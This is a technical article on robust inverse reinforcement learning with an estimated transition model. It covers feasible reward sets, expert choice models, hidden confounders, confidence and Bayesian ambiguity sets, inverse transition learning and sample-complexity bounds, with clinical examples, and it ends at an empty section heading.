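# Robust inverse reinforcement learning when the transition model is estimated from data

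## What is inferred and which transition model is uncertain

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it did. The record is a set of demonstrations, usually by an expert, such as a driver's trips or a clinician's treatment decisions. From these, IRL infers a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation so that the expert's choices make sense as an attempt to get a high total score. Engineers use inferred rewards to train machines for tasks whose goal is hard to specify by hand. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps,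 which has 360 million parameters, was trained on 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Most IRL methods also need a transition model, which gives the probability of each next situation after each action. Textbook problems supply this model, but in practice people have to estimate it from limited records, and the estimate will be wrong somewhere. The error distorts the inferred reward, then further distorts the behaviour planned from that reward. Robust IRL methods are designed to produce a usable plan despite this error.

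### The decision problem

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a transition model P(s' | s, a), a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the decision-maker sees the state s, picks an action a, collects r(s, a) and moves to state s' with probability P(s' | s, a). "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to fix the distribution of the next state. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and its discounted return is

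R(π, P) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The value function V^π(s) is the same expectation for a process that starts in s. The Q-function is the expected return from taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V^π(s').

A policy is optimal if, in each state, it takes only actions with the highest Q*, the Q-value that assumes optimal choices from then on. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy picks one fixed action for each state.

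His notes contain a three-state example. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state with probability 1 − p. Action 2 swaps the two probabilities. Both states lead back to the start. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the others. With discount factor γ, always taking action 1 gives an expected return of γp / (1 − γ²) from the start state. For γ = 0.9 and p = 0.7, this is 3.32, compared with 1.42 for action 2. Action 2 becomes the better choice when p falls below one half.

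### The same problem with the reward missing

An IRL problem gives demonstrations and an MDP without its reward function r. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains the expert's policy, or the observed trajectories if the policy is unknown.

In the three-state example, suppose that the expert always takes action 1 and that the good and bad states have unknown rewards g and b. The Q-values of the two actions differ by γ(2p − 1)(g − b). If p = 0.7, the expert's choice implies g ≥ b. An observer who wrongly believes that p = 0.4 infers the opposite, b ≥ g, from the same behaviour.

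Even with p known exactly, g ≥ b is all that the behaviour establishes. The payoffs could be 1 and 0, or 50 and 49, or both zero, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the optimal policies alone. A less obvious family of equivalent rewards comes from what Ng and colleagues called potential-based shaping in 1999. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and set

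r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) h(s') − h(s).

Each step adds the expected discounted h of the next state, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole trajectory, all the h terms cancel except −h at the starting state, which no policy can influence. So r and r_h lead to the same optimal behaviour. However, the cancellation depends on P, and Rawat and Rust stress that under a different transition model the two rewards generally lead to different optimal behaviour, although no demonstration under P could have distinguished them.

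A policy over |S| states and |A| actions has |S|(|A| − 1) free parameters, whereas a reward r(s, a) has |S||A|. The reward therefore has one extra parameter per state, which corresponds to the freedom in h. Econometricians often remove this freedom by assuming they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption far from innocuous, because a wrong anchor reward still fits the observed behaviour perfectly.

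The alternative is to keep the whole set. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert's observed behaviour is optimal. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) writes it as the set of rewards for which Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) ≤ 0 for every state and action, with π the expert's policy: no single deviation helps. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also has an explicit form, for problems with a fixed number of steps. Its discounted counterpart is a recipe. Choose any number V(s) for each state and any penalty c(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action that the expert never takes, with c = 0 for the actions the expert does take, and set

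r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V(s') − c(s, a).

A reward is feasible if and only if it has this form. The form depends on P, so a change in the transition model shifts the entire feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy leaves more than one feasible reward, whether the expert is optimal or somewhat worse.

### What the method assumes about the expert

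To infer a reward from behaviour, a method must assume something about how the expert chooses actions. The simplest assumption, used for the feasible set above, is that the expert acts optimally. Under this assumption, a single suboptimal action in the demonstrations can rule out the true reward.

The Boltzmann expert makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q*(s, a')).

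In the Boltzmann model, β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches exact optimality. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, the expert takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. Ramachandran and Amir built the first Bayesian version of IRL on this model in 2007, because it gives the likelihood of the demonstrations under each candidate reward. People do not really choose this way, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much that matters. If the analyst wants a reward that ranks all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of β but no other misspecification, while the assumption of exact optimality tolerates no misspecification at all.

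Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, leads to a similar formula. It assumes a reward that is linear in known features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), with the weights w as the reward parameters. Among all policies whose expected discounted feature totals match the expert's, it selects the most random one, meaning the one with the highest causal entropy E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]. The weights w are the multipliers on the matching constraints. The resulting policy again takes actions in proportion to exp(Q), but this Q is computed using log Σ_a exp(Q(s', a)) as the value of the next state instead of the maximum over actions. This expert therefore accounts for the noise in its later choices, whereas the Boltzmann expert assumes its later choices will be optimal. The algorithm repeatedly solves for Q under the current w, runs the resulting policy forward to get its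 feature totals, and moves w in the direction of the expert's totals minus the policy's. The first two steps both use P.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

Planning has a second formulation, which the later objectives modify. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state:

u(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The return is then a plain weighted sum, r · u = Σ r(s, a) u(s, a). A nonnegative vector u is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the flow into each state equals the flow out of it, so an optimal policy solves the linear program

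maximise r · u
subject to Σ_a u(s', a) = p₀(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s' | s, a) u(s, a) for every state s', and u ≥ 0.

Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.7, always taking action 1 gives discounted visits of 5.26 to the start, 3.32 to the good state and 1.42 to the bad one. These sum to 1 / (1 − γ) = 10, as they do for every policy. Only the good state gives a reward, so the return is 3.32, as before.

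In this program, the reward appears only in the objective and P appears only in the constraints. An analyst who is unsure of the reward can therefore replace r · u with a more cautious objective and keep the constraints, which leaves the set of achievable u unchanged. Uncertainty about P is harder to handle because each candidate model has its own set of achievable u. For this reason, Grand-Clément uses value functions instead of occupancy measures when the transitions are uncertain.

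### Four transition models

So far P has stood for a single transition model, but any application involves at least four, and much confusion in this area comes from treating two of them as one. Medicine is a convenient example because researchers have already used IRL to model clinicians' decisions in sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes.

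| Transition model | In the hospital | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The one the expert acted in | How patients on the ward really responded | The outcomes in the records |
| The one the expert believed in | How the clinician expected them to respond | The clinician's choices |
| The one estimated from data, or nominal model P̂ | Response rates computed from the recorded variables | The inferred reward and the planned policy |
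| The one in which the learned policy will run | How future patients, perhaps elsewhere, will respond | The return that the policy actually earns |

The nominal model can be wrong about how the ward behaves simply because there is too little data. The probability of moving from state s to s' under action a is usually estimated as the fraction of times the clinician took a in s that led to s'. If the clinician never took a in s, the estimator in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives every next state equal probability, a placeholder that carries no information about patients.

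Collecting more data does not correct P̂ if the records omit a variable that the expert used to choose actions. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. The doctors see the blood pressure, but the dataset omits it. Suppose each treatment works for 90% of the patients it suits and 30% of the others. In the records both treatments succeed 90% of the time, because the doctors matched them to the right patients, so a planner who relies on P̂ would be indifferent between them. Yet giving A to everyone would succeed 45% of the time, and giving B to everyone 75%. The inferred reward is also wrong. Patients who look identical in the data get A a quarter of the time and B three quarters of the time, so under a Boltzmann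 model the doctors appear to choose noisily with a mild preference for B, when in fact blood pressure determined every choice. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates a clinician who acts on unrecorded context in this way, and finds that the biased transition model distorts the predicted course of patients' health.

The clinician's beliefs about the dynamics are a separate source of uncertainty. A doctor who overestimates a drug's side effects will avoid it, and an observer who assumes the doctor's beliefs are accurate will conclude that the doctor cares unusually much about side effects. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and it is implicit in most IRL work. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) was an early attempt to do without it. The method first learns what users believe about the dynamics from tasks whose reward is known, then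 uses those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks. Rawat and Rust cite a similar study of professional tennis servers, where the reward is plainly winning the game and the unknown is what each server believes about the effect of serving left or right. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate both the reward and the beliefs at once. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that without some further restriction, a truly high reward can't be distinguished from a falsely optimistic belief.

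Finally, the policy may run in a new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards learned under one transition model and used under another, with a sepsis simulator as the test. In principle, this transfer can fail badly even when the two models are close. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two transition models differ at all, then for each of the standard expert models, some rewards explain the same demonstrations equally well but are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

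For example, suppose the reward also depends on the next state, and a treatment at one hospital leads to recovery with probability 0.8 and relapse with probability 0.2. Adding 1 to the reward for recovery and subtracting 4 from the reward for relapse leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the expert behaves the same way. At a second hospital, where the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the same adjustments change the expected reward by −0.25. Multiplying both adjustments by 100 makes that change −25, while the change at the first hospital remains zero. The theorem concerns what demonstrations alone cannot exclude. A prior, or a reward built from a few sensible features, can exclude such rewards, but how well the result transfers then depends on that choice. Observing the expert in two sufficiently different environments can also identify the reward up to a constant, according to a proof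 by Cao and colleagues that Rawat and Rust report.

### Chance and ignorance

More data reduces uncertainty about the reward and uncertainty about the transition model in different ways. Demonstrations narrow the range of plausible rewards only down to the ambiguity described above. Transition counts give accurate estimates of P for the actions that the expert took often, but very little information about the rest, which are often the actions a new policy would take.

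Neither should be confused with randomness in outcomes. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of an online shop that suggests products to customers. If the shop knows the probability of each response, choosing what to suggest is a planning problem, even though the shop can't foresee what the next customer will do. If it has to learn the probabilities, it is uncertain about them as well as about the next response. The same distinction applies on the ward. A treatment that worked for 7 of 10 patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35 to 93%, and one that worked for 700 of 1,000 has an interval of 67 to 73%. The extra 990 patients remove most of the uncertainty about the success rate, but the treatment still has about a 30% chance of failing for the next patient.

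This matters for any cautious objective, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of cases. Those cases can be the unluckiest patients under one known model or the least favourable of many plausible models. The two calculations can favour different treatments, so calling a policy "risk-averse" means little unless the reader knows which cases the objective averages over.

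In practice, the analyst first estimates P̂ and how far it may be off, then uses P̂ to infer the reward or a set of plausible rewards. The analyst next chooses what the policy should optimize: the return under P̂, the worst return over a set of possible transition models, an average return that gives extra weight to bad cases, or the amount of model error it can withstand while reaching a target return under P̂. Checking the resulting policy needs more than P̂ alone, because a policy that exploits an error in P̂ will appear to perform very well when evaluated under P̂.

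## Estimating the transition model and its uncertainty

### Counting transitions

With finitely many states and actions, the usual estimate of the transition model is a table of frequencies. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the data show action a in state s, and N(s, a, s') the number of those times that s' came next. The nominal model is

P̂(s' | s, a) = N(s, a, s') / N(s, a).

The count-based estimate gives the recorded transitions the highest probability of any transition model. If the data never show action a in state s, its formula divides zero by zero and the analyst has to supply a distribution. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses the uniform placeholder mentioned earlier, which does no harm because the paper treats every possible distribution as a candidate. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and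 colleagues, 2026) adds 0.001 to every count before dividing. This also produces a uniform row for an unvisited pair, and it keeps rare next states from getting probability zero. In some of its comparisons, *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) instead treats next states missing from the data as impossible. That is risky with small counts, because a side effect that strikes one patient in 50 has a 36% chance of not appearing among 50 patients.

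Demonstrations leave many state-action pairs unvisited because experts avoid actions they think are bad. In 1,000 visits to a state, the Boltzmann expert from the earlier example, with β = 5, takes the worse of the two actions only about 7 times. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the count, so it is about 12 times larger for the worse action. An optimal expert would provide no data on that action.

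Even a large dataset can have no examples of some treatments in some states. Benac and colleagues took about 100,000 transitions from 1,684 intensive-care admissions and sorted them into 36 patient states and 4 treatments, an average of nearly 700 transitions per state-treatment pair. Yet in one state, clinicians never gave intravenous fluids alone. Patients in that state were alert but had low blood pressure, poor oxygenation and very high creatinine, a sign of failing kidneys. A planner still has to compare fluids alone with the other treatments there, and more records from the same clinicians would probably not help.

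Even a learner that chooses its own actions can face this problem. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, by Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), is about learners that explore a training environment and must then perform well in a somewhat different one. Some states that matter in the second environment may be almost unreachable in the first. They prove that, without further assumptions, every learning algorithm has some task on which its total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of training episodes. An analyst with a fixed set of demonstrations is worse off because they cannot choose which actions the data contain.

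### How far the counts can be off

A common measure of the error in one row of P̂ is the L1 distance, ‖P̂ − P‖₁ = Σ_s' |P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a)|. It runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of probability assigned to the wrong next states. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 that with S states and n observations of the pair,

P(‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

The L1 distance is twice the largest gap between estimated and true probability over all sets of next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of overestimating any one set's probability by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/2). The estimates for the empty set and the full set are always exact, so summing over the other 2^S − 2 sets gives the bound. *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) presents it as a bound for the classical problem of estimating any categorical distribution from samples.

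Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% confidence radius. For 10 states:

| Observations n of each pair | ε for one pair | Probability that may be misplaced | ε for all 40 pairs at once, with 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 22% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 7% | 0.17 |

The last column splits the 5% failure probability equally among the 40 pairs. This split has little effect, because the failure probability enters only through a logarithm. The number of states matters much more. For a fixed ε, doubling the number of states doubles the number of pairs and requires about twice as many observations per pair, so the dataset must be about four times as large.

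Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, improve the L1 bound for large numbers of states. But they note that if the true distribution is uniform and n is at least 15 times S, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the truth, another standard measure of error, is at least (S − 1)/(2n). So n has to be well above S for this error to be small, whichever inequality the analyst uses.

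The bound also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, and a hidden variable can make that distribution the wrong one to estimate. In the earlier example of unrecorded blood pressure, more records would shrink ε without correcting the misleading success rate.

### Dirichlet posteriors and smaller ambiguity sets

The Bayesian alternative describes the uncertainty in each row by a probability distribution over possible rows. The Dirichlet distribution is convenient because its parameters behave like counts. If the prior for a row has parameters α(s') and the data add counts N(s, a, s'), the posterior is Dirichlet with parameters α(s') + N(s, a, s'). The posterior mean of each transition probability is its parameter divided by the sum of the row's parameters. To sample a whole transition model, the analyst draws one row from the posterior for each state and action.

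For an unvisited pair, the posterior equals the prior, so the choice of prior matters. If every α is 1, all distributions over next states are equally likely. If every α is 0.001, the mean is still uniform, but nearly every sample puts almost all its probability on a single next state. This second prior describes an analyst who is sure that the outcome is deterministic but does not know which outcome it is, even though it looks weaker than the first.

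Petrik and Russell use posterior samples to build ambiguity sets. They measure each sample's L1 distance from the posterior mean and set the radius to the smallest distance that covers the required share of samples. Their running example has three possible next states, which appear 3, 2 and 5 times in the data. With a prior of (1, 1, 1), the posterior parameters are (4, 3, 6). At 90% confidence, the L1 bound gives a radius of 0.90, while the ball that holds 90% of the posterior has a radius of only about 0.50. The bound's radius is larger because it has to hold for every possible true distribution, including the hardest to estimate, while the posterior set only has to cover distributions that are plausible given these data and this prior.

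Their own method, robustification with sensible value functions (RSVF), fits the ambiguity set to how the planner uses it. A planner uses a row p only through the expected value of the next state, p · v, where v lists the values of the next states. If v is known, the analyst can compute p · v for every posterior sample and read off the low quantile. The set then needs to contain just one distribution whose p · v is at or below that quantile. In practice v depends on the set, so RSVF solves the robust problem, adds the resulting v to a list, and builds the smallest set that contains such a distribution for every v on the list. It repeats these steps until the current set already meets this condition for the new v.

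Suppose that in the example only the third next state has any value. Its true probability is 0.5, and the three approaches give these lower limits:

| Ambiguity set | Lowest probability of the third state | Guarantee at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence set from the L1 bound | 0.05 | Whatever the truth, at least 90% of datasets give a set that contains it |
| Bayesian credible set | 0.21 | Given these data and the prior, the set contains the truth with probability 90% |
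| RSVF | 0.29 | Given these data and the prior, the estimated return of the chosen policy is too high with probability at most 10% |

A set that contains the true transition model gives a valid lower bound on the return of every policy, under any reward. RSVF's set is less general because it is built for one policy and one value function, and Petrik and Russell assume that the reward is known. In IRL each candidate reward has its own value function, so an analyst would have to rerun RSVF for each one. A credible set depends only on the transition data, so the same set can be used for every candidate reward.

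In Petrik and Russell's simplest experiment, with five next states and a 95% target, a valid method may overestimate the return up to 5% of the time. The confidence and credible sets never overestimated it, so they were more cautious than necessary, while RSVF did so 5% of the time. Planning with the posterior mean gave the most accurate estimates but no meaningful protection against overestimation. On RiverSwim, a standard test problem with several states, the credible sets with an uninformative prior were only slightly tighter than the confidence sets. RSVF was clearly tighter but still too cautious, since it never overestimated the return. The credible sets had a larger advantage over the confidence sets on a model of population growth, where the prior contained real knowledge of the dynamics.

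The caution should decrease as data accumulate, but only for actions the data cover. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) evaluates a policy by a risk measure over a Dirichlet posterior and proves that the gap between this estimate and the policy's true value shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the total number of observations. The proof assumes that each action the policy takes keeps a fixed share of the data, which fails when the policy departs from the expert's usual actions.

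### Ensembles for continuous states

Counting fails when states are continuous, because exactly the same blood pressure or robot position almost never occurs twice. Analysts usually fit a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts a distribution over next states, often by outputting the mean and variance of a Gaussian. To gauge the uncertainty, they train an ensemble of these networks, each from a different random starting point and often on a different resample of the data. The spread between the networks' mean predictions represents ignorance about the model, while the variance that a single network predicts represents chance in the outcome. MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020) labels a state-action pair as unknown when the largest gap between any two members' predictions exceeds a threshold.

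Large disagreement among ensemble members is a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak evidence that a prediction is right, because they share their data and usually their architecture. Suppose the records cover drug doses up to 10 mg, and blood pressure rises by about 2 mmHg for each milligram. Every member may extrapolate that line to a rise of 40 mmHg at 20 mg, even if the real response levels off at 20 mmHg. A hidden variable would also bias every member in the same way, so they would agree on a wrong prediction.

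Resampling has a similar weakness even with plain counts. If a state-action pair appears three times with the same outcome each time, every resample that includes it predicts that outcome with certainty. A Dirichlet posterior with two possible outcomes and a uniform prior instead gives the observed outcome a mean probability of 0.8, with a 5% chance that the true probability is below 0.47. Held-out transitions can't test the ensemble on actions missing from the training data, because they come from the same expert and lack those actions too.

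### Learning the transition model from the expert's choices

All the estimates so far use only what happened after each action. The expert's choice of action is also evidence. If a competent clinician never uses a treatment in some state, and the goal is known, then the treatment probably leads somewhere worse. Benac and colleagues turn this into a method called Inverse Transition Learning (ITL). It assumes that the expert takes only actions whose Q-value is within ε of the best, and that every other action is at least ε worse than each of those. (This ε is a gap in value, unrelated to the L1 radius.) The method has four steps:

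1. Compute P̂ from the smoothed counts.
2. In each visited state, label the actions the expert took as valid and the rest as invalid. For the hospital data, a treatment had to make up at least 5% of the choices in a state to count as valid.
3. Find the transition model closest to P̂ under which valid actions have Q-values within ε of each other and at least ε above every invalid action. The distance is a sum of squared changes weighted by the counts, so well-observed transitions move least.
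4. Compute the optimal policy under the new model. If it breaks any of the conditions, add constraints based on the new values and solve again.

Step 3 needs an approximation. The difference in Q-value between actions a and b is

r(s, a) − r(s, b) + γ Σ_s' [P(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, b)] V(s'),

and V itself depends on P, which makes the exact set of acceptable models irregular. ITL holds V fixed at its value under the current model. The constraints are then linear in P, and a standard solver for quadratic programs finds the answer quickly.

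In the three-state example from the previous section, suppose the expert always takes action 1, which leads to the good state with probability 0.7. The analyst knows the rewards but has no data on action 2. Let q be the probability that action 2 leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.27, the constraint is 0.9(0.7 − q) ≥ 0.27, so q can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. The true value is 0.3. The analyst can therefore choose the right action but can't tell how much worse the other one is.

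A Bayesian version draws samples from the Dirichlet posterior and keeps only those that satisfy the constraints. Simple rejection sampling discards almost every sample, so Benac and colleagues use a sampler that moves through the space of transition models and bounces off the constraint boundaries, which lowers the rejection rate to 20–60%.

They tested both versions on a 25-state grid and on ten randomly generated 15-state problems. In about 40% of the states, the simulated expert had more than one near-optimal action. The main competitor was the method of Herman and colleagues, which in this comparison had the true reward and estimated only the dynamics. The table shows the share of states in which the learned policy chose a near-optimal action, including under a new reward that the expert had not pursued:

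| Test | Counts | Herman and colleagues | ITL | Bayesian ITL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Grid, new reward | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Random problems | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Random problems, new reward | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

On the grid, ITL matched the competitor after 0.32 seconds of training, while the competitor took 117 seconds and the Bayesian version took about four hours. The average return over the worst 5% of datasets was about 110 for ITL, 109 for the competitor and −5 for plain counts.

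The transition model improved much less than the decisions. Its total variation from the truth fell from 141.4 to 137.1 on the grid and from 111.1 to 102.0 on the random problems. The Bayesian samples were further from the truth than the plain counts in both settings. This fits the three-state example, where the constraints rank the actions under one reward but leave much of P undetermined. It may also explain the weak results under a new reward on the random problems, where the Bayesian version did worse than counting.

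The intensive-care test used the hospital data described above on patients treated for low blood pressure. The reward fell by 10 points for each step of deterioration in oxygenation, blood pressure or creatinine. With ε = 5, the ITL policy chose a treatment that clinicians also used in 100% of states, compared with 52% for plain counts and 56% for Herman and colleagues' method. It matched the clinicians' top choice in 51% of states, compared with 33% for plain counts and 31% for Herman and colleagues' method. The 100% is nearly guaranteed, because the constraints make every treatment that clinicians avoided look worse than the ones they used. These scores don't measure whether patients would have done better.

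ITL also depends on the expert being right. If clinicians avoid a drug because they overestimate its side effects, the constraints build that mistake into the transition model. A good treatment can also be missing from a small dataset by chance, and ITL will then count it as a bad one.

ITL takes the reward as given, which is the main obstacle to using it for IRL. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023), an earlier version of the work, draws this contrast with IRL directly. When both the reward and the transition model are unknown, the constraint in the three-state example becomes 0.9(0.7 − q)(g − b) ≥ 0.27, where g and b are the rewards of the good and bad states. A value of q = 0.9 now satisfies the constraint if b exceeds g by 1.5. The expert's choice no longer bounds q, because a different reward can make up for a wrong transition model.

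Benac and colleagues try learning the reward and the transition model together on the grid, by penalizing departures from a prior guess at the reward. The average return was 115.4, compared with 115.7 when the reward was known. But the prior guess already put the correct reward of 10 on the goal state and zero everywhere else, so the method only had to learn the penalties in other states.

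## How errors in the transition model reach the inferred reward

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error in the inferred reward when the analyst treats P̂ as exact. It compares whole feasible reward sets, so the bound does not depend on how an IRL algorithm picks one reward from the set.

### The error bound

Every feasible reward has the form given earlier:

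r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V(s') − c(s, a).

Here V is the expert's value function under r, and c(s, a) is the amount by which an avoided action falls short of the expert's choice. To find a similar reward in the estimated set, keep the same V and c, replace P with P̂, and drop the penalty c for every action that the estimated expert policy π̂ takes. The new reward r̂ has the required form, so it is feasible for the estimated problem. Subtracting it from r gives

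|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ c(s, a) · 1[π̂ takes a in s but the expert does not] + γ |Σ_s' V(s') (P − P̂)(s' | s, a)|.

The first term, the policy term, is zero unless the analyst wrongly believes that the expert takes an action. This happens, for instance, in a state with no demonstrations if the estimator assumes that every action there is equally likely. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, p = 0.7 and a reward of 1 in the good state, the penalty c is 0.36 for action 2. An analyst who thinks the expert also takes action 2 drops this penalty, so r̂ for that action is 0.36 when the true reward is zero.

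Metelli and colleagues point out that the policy term is asymmetric. The analyst needs to identify only one of the expert's actions in each state to find an estimated reward near each true one, but all of them to find a true reward near each estimated one. The two requirements coincide if the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

The transition term is the error in the expected value of the next state. In the three-state example, V is 3.98 in the good state and 2.98 in the bad one. If the analyst estimates p as 0.6 instead of 0.7, action 1 looks worse than it is, so r̂ includes a compensating bonus of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 for taking it.

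The bonus is small because both states lead immediately back to the start, so their values differ by only 1. Suppose instead that the process stays in whichever state it reaches, collecting 1 per step in the good state and nothing in the bad one. The values then differ by 1/(1 − γ) = 10, and the same error in p changes the reward by 0.9. At γ = 0.99, it changes the reward by 9.9. The transition term grows with the horizon because one misjudged transition affects all the rewards that follow it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the bound to problems with H steps, where the number of remaining steps replaces 1/(1 − γ). The transition term can then be largest at the first step, and it vanishes at the last.

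Planning with the wrong reward adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). If r̂ is off by at most δ everywhere, any policy's return is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the policy that is optimal under r̂ loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under r. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy term is zero, δ is at most γ/(2(1 − γ)) times the largest L1 distance between a row of P and the same row of P̂. The loss is therefore at most γ/(1 − γ)² times that distance. Suppose P̂ misplaces 1% of the probability, an L1 distance of 0.02. At γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8, out of a maximum return of 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 198, which is useless because no return can exceed 100. These figures assume that the planner knows the new environment exactly. They also treat every state-action pair as equally important, although an error in a state that policies rarely reach adds little to the loss.

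### How many samples are enough, and how many are necessary

The published sample counts differ mainly in whether the estimate has to be accurate for one reward or for every feasible reward. If the reward is fixed in advance, V is fixed too, and the transition term is the error in estimating a single average. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 observations of a state-action pair, Hoeffding's inequality limits this term to 0.39 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of states. If the estimate has to be accurate for every feasible reward, the limit must hold for the least favourable V, which requires the L1 bound. The limit is then 0.63 with 10 states and 1.71 with 100.

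Metelli and colleagues assume a reward fixed in advance and a simulator that returns a next state and an expert action for any state-action pair the learner queries. They measure the error in the optimal Q-values in a target environment with a known transition model. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* keeps the simulator but requires accuracy for the whole feasible set of rewards, and includes the first lower bound for that problem. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) study learning without a simulator, both from a fixed dataset and through the learner's own exploration. They average the error in values over the states that a policy visits.

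The table gives the counts for S states, A actions, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, omitting constants and most logarithms. The simulator rows count single transitions, and the others count episodes of H steps.

| Data | What must be accurate | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Optimal Q-values for one fixed reward | γ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | no bound given |
| Simulator | Every reward in the feasible set | H³SA(S + log(1/δ)) / ε² | the same |
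| Fixed records | Values along one chosen policy, for every feasible reward | H⁴S²C / ε² | H²SC · min(S, A) / ε² |
| Own exploration | Values along any policy, for every feasible reward | H⁴S²A / ε² | H³SA · min(S, A) / ε² |

According to the first row, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required data by about 12,000. C in the third row measures coverage. It is the ratio of how often the chosen policy visits each state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data, averaged over states and steps. C is 1 when the data come from the expert and the chosen policy is the expert's own. It is infinite, and the guarantee no longer holds, if the policy takes an action that the data collection could never include.

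Bounds that match in the table can still differ greatly in practice. One example has 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and transition probabilities that stay the same at every step, which replaces H³ with H² in the second row. The analyst wants rewards between −1 and 1 to be accurate to within 0.1 with 97% confidence. With its constants included, the lower bound is about 12,000 transitions, or 290 per state-action pair, while the upper bound is more than a billion. The two bounds grow at the same rate, but they are too far apart to show how much data the analyst should collect.

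Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because their counts resemble those for planning from data with a known reward. Their algorithm lowers the inferred reward where data are sparse, as other pessimistic offline methods do. However, their exploration theorem covers only values of ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 5 × 10⁻²² in the example above. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound of H⁵SA/ε² for uniform sampling with a simulator, but Zhao and colleagues criticize its accuracy measure because two problems can be at distance zero even when their feasible sets are clearly different. All of these counts grow with the number of states, and Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) note in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that none of the earlier algorithms for estimating the feasible set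 can handle large state spaces.

### Restricted rewards can flip

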